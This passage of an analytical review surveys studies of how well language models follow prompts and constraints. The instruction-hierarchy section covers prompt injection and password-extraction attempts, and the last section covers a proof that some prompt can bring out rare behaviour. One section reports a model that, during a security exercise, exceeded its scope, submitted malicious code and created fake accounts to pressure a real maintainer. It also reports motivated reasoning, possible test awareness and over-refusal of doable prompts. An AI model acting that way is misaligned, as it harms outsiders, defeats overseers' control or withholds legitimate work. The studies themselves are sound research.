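The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, but anyone could repeat the test on later ones using the probe's public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*. Evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different kind of test. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The three prompts were to improve the story and preserve its meaning, to just rewrite it, and to improve it and preserve the author's voice and emotional tone.

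Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve a story, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9". The table shows the average size of the changes in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

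| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Some of these changes are not side effects, since a user who asks for an improved story has invited some polishing. However, the models changed the style about as much when the prompt did not mention improvement, and asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32% on average. That request worked better on features the models tended to add than on those they tended to remove. It cut the increase in emotional words by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. It also made GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrect somewhat, using contractions slightly more often than the originals did.

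A more specific remedy is to name the quality that tends to disappear. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this after measuring how 12 common style requests affected each other in Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. A judge model compared answers written with each request, such as "Please be concise in your response", to answers written without any style request. It judged the concise answers more expert only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

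The effect of one attribute on another sometimes depended on which one the prompt asked for. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient 66.0% of the time, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. A simple correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot describe this difference.

Cho and colleagues then picked five pairs of qualities with strong side effects and asked for both qualities at once. Asking Llama 3 for expert as well as concise answers raised the share judged more expert than its ordinary answers from 28% to 71%, but lowered the share judged more concise from 81% to 48%. Activation steering towards expertise lowered the concise share even more, to 37%. An expert answer may need more words, or the judge may have mistaken length for expertise.

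Other pairs had no such conflict. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to be polite and efficient, its answers seemed both more efficient and more polite than with "polite" alone. The shop could therefore try "formal and easy to read" before settling for one or the other, and then check that the notice is both.

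## How many requirements can one response satisfy?

Suppose the shop now has eight constraints for every recall notice, such as writing three sentences, avoiding the word "defect" and using "refund" exactly twice. It requests notices for ten products, which makes 80 constraints, and the model meets 72 of them, a per-constraint pass rate of 90%. The joint pass rate, the share of notices that meet all eight of their constraints, depends on how the eight failures are distributed among the notices. If one notice breaks all eight constraints, the other nine notices pass and the joint rate is 90%. If eight notices break one constraint each, only two pass and the joint rate is 20%.

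Between these extremes lies the case where failures are independent, so that breaking one constraint makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. Then, for k constraints that are equally hard,

joint pass rate = (per-constraint pass rate)^k

If a model meets each of the eight constraints 90% of the time, it meets all eight 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. To produce a perfect notice 90% of the time, the shop's model would have to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time.

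### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures both rates for 15 models. Each prompt asks for a text that meets 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types, and programs check every constraint. One example is an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e", which rules out both "renewable" and "energy".

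A program discarded combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy. It rejected about a third of combinations with four constraints and about 98% of those with twelve, so the longest remaining lists contain only unusually compatible constraints.

The average per-constraint rate fell smoothly as the lists grew:

per-constraint pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint lowers the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. For eight constraints, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷ = 41%, which matches the measured rate. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. The joint rate at eight constraints was only 5.7%.

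The table shows the per-constraint rates (in percent) for six of the models and the number of constraints at which each model's joint rate first fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint rate below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
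| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 1 |

The other nine models all fell below 50% at two or three constraints. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but this describes only the two best models and counts a model as reliable if it succeeds half the time. Vasileva also suggests that GPT-5.5 could reach 90% compliance with about six constraints. But in the paper's own table, GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate at six was 85.8%, and the joint rate cannot be higher than that.

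Some of the low scores come from the test's token limit. Most models had 4,096 tokens for their reasoning and answer together. Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. In a later experiment with a higher token limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

Other scores are too high. When a prompt required blocks of program code, 82% of the passing responses contained empty blocks. Another constraint required seven sentences whose word counts formed the same sequence forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted and recounted its sentences but was still off by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

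Adding constraints reduced compliance with structural constraints about twice as much as compliance with vocabulary constraints. The models always wrote the right number of sentences when they had no other constraint, but averaged 54% over the whole test. A sentence count, like a word count, depends on everything else in the text. The models avoided a particular word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time over the whole test.

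### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the joint rate, each on three models. Asking Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised DeepSeek's joint rate by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did not raise Claude's.

In the third method, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each had five attempts at every prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any attempt met every constraint. If attempts were independent, a model with a 30% chance of success on every prompt would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), a gain of 53 points. Vasileva predicted gains of this size under that assumption, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The five attempts nearly always differed in wording, but they tended to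 fail on the same prompts.

Differences in difficulty between prompts can produce this result. If a model passes half the prompts 60% of the time and never passes the others, its average pass rate is still 30%. Five attempts at each prompt raise the share it passes at least once only to just under 50%, because trying again helps only with prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

Vasileva also included 444 impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". As expected, no model passed any of them. When a required word contained a banned letter, models kept the word at least 73% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. Adding two to six other constraints did not change which of these requirements they gave up. When a prompt both required and banned digits, models usually left the digits out.

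Some models also treated difficult requests as impossible. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for the Llama models.

### Do constraints fail independently?

Vasileva argues that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the rate of satisfying them all is roughly the product of the rates for each one. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. The highest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic on "DREAM" needs five sentences, so a model that writes six breaks both the acrostic and a limit of five sentences.

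The pooled figures do not support this argument. If failures were independent, a per-constraint rate of 41% would give a joint rate of 0.41⁸ = 0.08%, but the measured joint rate was 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Averaging over strong and weak models can produce such a gap. If half the models met each constraint 75% of the time and the other half 6% of the time, the average would be about 41%. If failures were independent, the strong models would meet all eight constraints 0.75⁸ = 10% of the time and the weak ones almost never, so the average joint rate would be 5%.

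The real models were less sharply divided. If we take each model's rate at eight constraints, raise it to the eighth power, and average the 15 results, we get about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that. Differences between models therefore explain only part of the 5.7%.

Within a single model, failures also tend to occur in the same responses. At five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus had a per-constraint rate of 80.2%, which would give a joint rate of 33% if failures were independent. Its actual joint rate was at least 50%, since it first fell below 50% at six constraints. For GPT-5.5 at six constraints, independent failures would give a joint rate of 40%, but the actual rate was again at least 50%.

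One likely cause is that some lists of constraints are easier than others, which raises the average joint rate just as differences between models do. Another is that some responses fail many constraints at once. Models had to put their answers between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only about half of its responses. Without the tags, the programs checked its reasoning along with the answer, which caused many of the constraints to fail.

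Even weak correlations have a large effect when there are many constraints. Eight constraints form 28 pairs. Suppose every pair had a correlation of 0.067 and responses satisfied each constraint 41% of the time. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, about 0.5% of responses would then satisfy all eight, six times the rate if the constraints were independent.

Vasileva also concludes that no choice of constraints can soften the decline, because almost no pairs had a negative correlation. This gets the sign backwards. A positive correlation raises the joint rate, because constraints that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together. A negative correlation would mean that meeting one constraint makes the other harder to meet. The shop may therefore lose little by combining "exactly three sentences" with "one sentence each on the fault, the return and the refund", since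 a notice that meets the second also meets the first.

Other pairs of instructions do interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. They report that about 12% of the others failed significantly more often than the instructions' separate rates predicted, although their confidence interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%. For one such pair, the model never managed to both write exactly five bullets and include a section for assumptions.

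One choice can also break several constraints at once. In one example, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, which made it fail four of the other seven instructions, including one to use only lowercase.

Anand and Chattaraj also gave models up to 20 instructions at a time and left contradictions in because real prompts contain them too. With one instruction, the models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, the share of instructions followed fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. A perfect score was usually impossible with 20 instructions, because a random 20 of the 22 available include both of the contradictory word limits 82% of the time.

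They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the lists, grouping related instructions and stating which one takes priority in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewriting raised the per-constraint rate by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that uses a small model can rewrite its instructions once and reuse the new version for every customer.

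### Is the decline a phase transition?

Vasileva calls the collapse in joint success a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing. The formula fitted to the joint rate describes something more gradual:

joint pass rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Apart from the tiny constant at the end, each added constraint multiplies the joint rate by about 0.69. This factor is the same for the second constraint as for the tenth, so there is no threshold at which the pattern changes. The largest drops in percentage points come at the start because the joint rate is highest then.

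An average over 15 models could hide sudden drops in individual ones. For two of Anand and Chattaraj's three models, the best-fitting curve started flat and then bent downward. In Vasileva's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-constraint rate fell by 25 points when prompts went from two constraints to three, although its small token allowance may have contributed. Adding one constraint never lowered GPT-5.5's rate by more than about 12 points.

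The decline is also regular enough to predict. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. A simple statistical model, fitted to results from prompts with up to nine instructions and using only the number of instructions, predicted the joint rate at ten with an average error of 3 points. Users can still set a practical limit, such as the number of constraints at which half the responses fail, based on how much failure they will accept.

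### Constraints added during a conversation

Users often add requirements one at a time. In *ComplexIF*, constraints appear at different points in a conversation, and the final response has to satisfy them all. Programs check 1,245 of the tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench and four to ten user messages. In one task, the user first asks for an explanation after every quoted word in a poem, and later asks for each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the second rule by following a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light", while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

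The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The table shows joint pass rates in percent.

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 |

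The average per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40% as constraints were added, whereas it declined in Vasileva's test. The joint rate fell because models had to meet more constraints at once. Failures again clustered, and every model passed more tasks than it would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three.

The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint in at least one of up to eight attempts. This filter removed impossible tasks, along with possible ones that the generating model could not do, so these scores are higher than they would be on unfiltered requests. It probably also made the decline look less steep. A task with three difficult constraints is less likely to pass the filter than a task with one, so the remaining three-constraint tasks may contain easier constraints.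 That could be why the per-constraint rate did not fall.

A task passes the filter if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so tasks that pass can still be hard. In one analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and only 4% were solved by all of them. The researchers also reduced the share of common constraint types and single-constraint tasks, so the overall average depends on the mixture they chose.

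Lengthening the conversation from four to ten user messages made no detectable difference. Models met constraints from the first message about as often as those given just before the final response, so the difficulty was apparently in satisfying the requirements together rather than in retaining them.

More reasoning helped a lot. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%, but it also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% with low reasoning effort to 23.1% with high effort. Vasileva's planning prompt may have failed because it told models how to begin without giving them more room to reason. The larger token allowance did help DeepSeek. These gains also make the ranking in *ComplexIF* less fair, because the Claude and Gemini models used reasoning in the main test and most of the others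 did not.

Another 1,471 tasks test requirements such as tone, audience and persona, mostly using LLM judges. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. Tasks had an average of 6.8 requirements, and the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement ranged from 53.0% for Qwen3.5 4B to 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That share averaged 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20.

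Changing the judge moved a model's joint rate by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected how the models ranked. Harada and colleagues measured a joint rate of 81.5% when GPT-4o checked responses to five instructions, but 57.4% when programs checked them.

### Constraints that apply to separate sections

A long document can have many requirements without any one passage having to satisfy them all. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with LIFT-Bench, the benchmark that accompanies their LIFT-Train dataset. Most of its tasks give the model an outline and attach constraints to individual sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German and use "tournament" at least three times, but these rules do not apply to the section on how teams qualify.

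They also wrote "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response. The table shows scores out of 100 for long documents with the fewest and the most constraints, and for the two sets of flat tasks.

| Model | Sections, fewest constraints | Sections, most constraints | Flat, fewer constraints | Flat, more constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 91 | 71 | 72 |
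| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 89 | 66 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 84 | 65 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92 | 83 | 64 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 96 | 92 | 85 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67 | 47 | 73 | 68 |

The frontier models lost only 4 to 9 points as constraints accumulated across sections, while GPT-5 nano lost 20. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at sections whose own number of constraints stayed fixed while other sections gained more. Scores for these sections fell by about 1.5% per step for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

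Part of the contrast with Vasileva's results comes from the scoring. LIFT-Bench reports a weighted average of the constraints met, which resembles a per-constraint rate. If a model met each of 30 constraints 91% of the time and failures were independent, only 6% of its documents would meet all 30. A model can therefore score 91 even if very few of its documents meet every constraint.

Scoring does not explain the whole difference, since GPT-5.5's per-constraint success rate fell from 98% to 53% in Vasileva's test. The constraints in that test were more demanding, and they all applied to the same short text. When a paragraph has to meet a word limit, form an acrostic and avoid a banned letter, changing a word to satisfy one constraint can break another. By contrast, writing a history section in German doesn't prevent the next section from being in English.

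The flat tasks suggest that scope matters, because frontier models scored much lower on them even when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Scores hardly changed between the two flat sets, so the number of constraints does not seem to be what made these tasks hard. But the flat prompts also ran the constraints together in prose, and the constraints were not checked for contradictions. GPT-5 nano did better on flat tasks than on outlines, perhaps because it struggled with the outlines themselves.

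The shop could divide a leaflet into sections, one for the dates, one for the return instructions and one for a formal apology. It could then check each section and ask the model to rewrite only those that fail. This would not help with the three-sentence notice, because all eight constraints apply to the same few words.

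## Does control hold when the wording, conversation or setting changes?

A shop that has tested its recall prompt knows how the model responds to that exact prompt at the start of a conversation. In daily use, employees will word the request differently or send it after a long exchange about something else. A customer may ask the model to do the opposite of what the shop instructed. If the shop gives the model tools, the model can also take actions as well as write. Any of these changes can weaken control that looked reliable in the test.

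### Rewording a familiar prompt

IFEval includes only one version of each prompt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a language model to write nine variants of every prompt and called the result IFEval++. One original asks for "a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep" and sets a minimum of 400 words. The variants come in three kinds:

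- **Rephrasing:** the prompt asks for "a blog-style article describing the best strategies" for sleeping well, with the same minimum length.
- **Added requirement:** the prompt also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The verifier still checks only the length.
- **Changed requirement:** the length becomes "around 450 words".

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models and counted a case as reliable only if the model passed the original and all nine variants. The figures are percentages of cases.

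| Model | Original prompt | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 |

These drops look worse than they are because a case counts as a pass only if the model passes all ten prompts. Joint pass rates are lower than per-constraint rates for the same reason. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster in the same cases. A single rewording had little effect, and GPT-5 passed both the original and one rephrased version in 93.3% of cases. An employee who rewords the shop's prompt once will probably notice no difference, but a company whose customers phrase a request in hundreds of ways will see some failures.

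Some variants, such as "around 450 words", are also harder than the original. But a smaller experiment shows sensitivity that difficulty can't explain. Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail in many cases, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

Of the remedies they tried, a form of best-of-N sampling was the most effective. It lifted Qwen3-4B, a small model, above Llama-3.3-70B.

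### Fifty turns of conversation

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The constraints, such as "All responses must be snarky", came from real chatbot conversations, and a language model wrote questions that an invented person might ask during the day. Eleven models answered the questions, and a judge model checked every reply against every constraint still in force.

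When the user gave one constraint in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. With three constraints in the first message, it fell by 38%. When the user started with one and added two more later, it fell by 63%, partly because the last replies had to meet three constraints instead of one. But even with three constraints in force, models did worse when the user had added them one at a time than when the user had given them all at the start. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models, lost up to 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated.

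The judge wrongly rejected about 11.5% of a set of answers written to satisfy their constraints, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. This shouldn't affect the decline much, because the judge assessed each reply separately. A more serious problem is that the oldest messages dropped out when a conversation outgrew a model's context, and they could include the one containing the constraint. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's decline, because Gemini accepts very long inputs.

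Accuracy recovered when the user replaced the old constraint with a new one. Even at turn 41, models followed a new constraint about as well as they had followed the first, although compliance then faded faster. A long conversation therefore didn't stop them from following an instruction they had just received, but they followed it less reliably as more replies came after it.

This helps explain why *ComplexIF* found no difference between conversations with four and ten user messages. If the 26% decline in SEQUOR were steady, six more turns would lower the score by only about 3%, which is easy to miss. Also, in *ComplexIF*, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies in advance, and the tested model wrote only the final one. In SEQUOR, each model had to continue from its own replies, so if it failed to be snarky in one reply, that reply stayed in the context as an example for the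 next one.

Models seem to rely on their own earlier answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that when users revealed a programming request piece by piece, models kept assumptions from their first attempts, and even their correct programs were 27% longer than those they wrote from a complete request. A direct test would be to put compliant replies into a 50-turn conversation and check whether the decline disappears.

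In the meantime, the shop could repeat its ban on "defect" just before asking for a notice. This would at least put the instruction close to the reply, although SEQUOR tested new constraints rather than reminders.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose a shop's system prompt bans the word "defect" and a customer asks the shop's chatbot to use the word twice. Developers want models to settle such conflicts by a fixed order of priority, called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt comes first, followed by the user's message, the conversation history and the output of tools. The shop is responsible for its chatbot, so its rules outrank the customer's. Tool output comes last because strangers may have written it. A web page can contain instructions for the model to abandon its task, an attack known as prompt injection.

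In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks. Each task came in three forms: with all instructions in one message, with compatible instructions at different priority levels, and with conflicting instructions at different priority levels. In one conflict, reproduced in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system message forbids commas and the user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan with at least three commas. The table shows average scores out of 100 for following the higher-priority instruction.

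| Model | Single message | Levels agree | Levels conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B was the best of these models when all the instructions were in one message and the worst when they conflicted, so following instructions and resolving conflicts between them are separate abilities. GPT-4o probably did best on conflicts because OpenAI had already trained its models on the hierarchy. The scoring is strict in that it penalises a model for asking which instruction to follow, even though the shop might want it to ask.

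Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used simpler conflicts. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposite constraints, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's, then swapped them. The six models followed the constraints 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, Qwen2.5-7B followed the system message over the user's in only 9.6% of responses on average, the lowest rate, and GPT-4o mini did so in 45.8%, the highest.

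A model that always followed its preferred constraint would score 50% on this test, because that constraint is in the system message half the time. All six models averaged below 50%. They also had strong preferences, and all of them favoured lowercase over capitals, answers of ten or more sentences over shorter ones, and leaving keywords out over including them.

Stating the priority in words worked much better than relying on the message's position. Geng and colleagues numbered the constraints and told the model which number to follow if they conflicted. Obedience to the priority constraint rose from 20.3% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 14.2% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. But a company can't number constraints that its customers haven't typed yet, and a general statement of the priority order is less effective. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports only limited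 gains from adding such a statement to the prompt, and further gains from combining it with activation steering.

Some failures on these tests wouldn't bother a developer. A company that asks for ten sentences by default may be happy for a customer to get four. It would care a great deal about a failure when the system message contains a password, as it does in two of IHEval's tasks. When users tried to make the model grant access without the password, GPT-4o scored 91.2 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 24.4.

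### Training models to respect the order

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and training has since improved considerably. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions, with new adversarial examples generated during training. The model's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. It also became more helpful on general safety evaluations, so it does not seem to have passed the tests by refusing too much, as models can learn to do.

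In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing training sets contained conflicts over how to do a task but none between two whole tasks. They made 9,544 conflicts of the second kind from pairs of simple text operations. In one, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap capitals and lowercase in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's request without carrying it out. A program can work out both the right and the wrong response, so nobody has to label the examples. The researchers then trained two models on these pairs of responses with DPO.

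The measure of success on IHEval and three other benchmarks was a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one. A model that scores 90 without a conflict and 63 with one gets 70%. Training raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, which started out stronger. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In one example, a file in a software project contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first.

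Surprisingly, such artificial exercises helped with realistic conflicts in several languages. They may have taught the models to treat lower-priority text as material to work on, even when it looks like an instruction. In a few cases, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that they had become too quick to disregard the lower-priority message. Chen and colleagues think ordinary examples without conflicts would help. They did not test attacks designed specifically against the trained models.

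The averages from these two studies come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's 70.0 on IHEval. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also points out that IHEval's tool tasks supply the tool calls and their results in advance, so the model never has to choose an action and deal with the results.

### Acting on facts in the context

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure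 the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During that run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had simply made a mistake, correcting the facts should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run with simulated tools and no internet access. When a long task outgrows a model's context, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

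The added facts changed Mythos 5's answers but didn't stop it from attacking. After about four edits, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

A stated fact therefore had far less effect than a prohibition. The model had to work out from the fact what it should do, much as it has to infer conduct from a trait in a persona prompt. But the test doesn't show that the same facts would fail in a system prompt or a user's request, where developers normally put the limits of a task. The edited summary also came from a run in which the attack was about to begin, and some of its statements contradicted each other. A developer should still state the limit itself as well as the facts behind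 it, and enforce it with technical restrictions, since even the explicit ban failed in 12% of samples.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often produced bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For example, it cited a file meant for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

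Five of the six other models in the replays also frequently attacked after similar edits, in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

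Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not complete an attack, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
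| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was zero for GPT-5.5 and higher for GPT-6 Astra. The zero is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output stated that its tools were returning invented results, so it might act differently in a real system.

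The improvement in Claude models is similarly hard to interpret. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the later models did so much more often. The later models may have become better at respecting limits or at recognising when someone is checking, and these results can't separate the two.

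## Which outputs can a prompt reach at all?

If a shop tries twenty prompts without getting the recall notice it wants, either no prompt can produce it or the shop hasn't found one that does. In the recreation experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people often failed to get outputs that the model had already produced.

One working prompt proves that an output is reachable, but proving that an output is unreachable requires ruling out every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to try, so the evidence comes from mathematical proofs, automated searches and random samples.

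### Making a rare behaviour common

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a behaviour that a model rarely shows. They were concerned with unwanted behaviour, but the mathematics is the same for a harmless one, such as writing chatty notices. They treat the model without a prompt as a mixture of two writers:

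P(text) = α × P_chatty(text) + (1 − α) × P_formal(text)

The weight α is the chatty writer's share. When a prompt contains chatty sentences, Bayes' rule increases that share, because the chatty writer was more likely to have written them. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The weight α is above zero.
- The chatty writer stays chatty after any prompt, with an average score of at least γ on a scale from −1 to 1.
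- The two writers are distinguishable. On average, each new sentence by the chatty writer raises the logarithm of P_chatty / P_formal by more than β, however many sentences came before it.

A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average chattiness to within ε of γ or higher. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose the chatty writer has a weight α of one in a thousand, β is 2 and ε is 0.05. The formula gives 5.6, so six sentences are enough. If the weight is one in a million, the formula gives 9.1, so ten are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about four sentences, because the required length depends on the logarithm of α.

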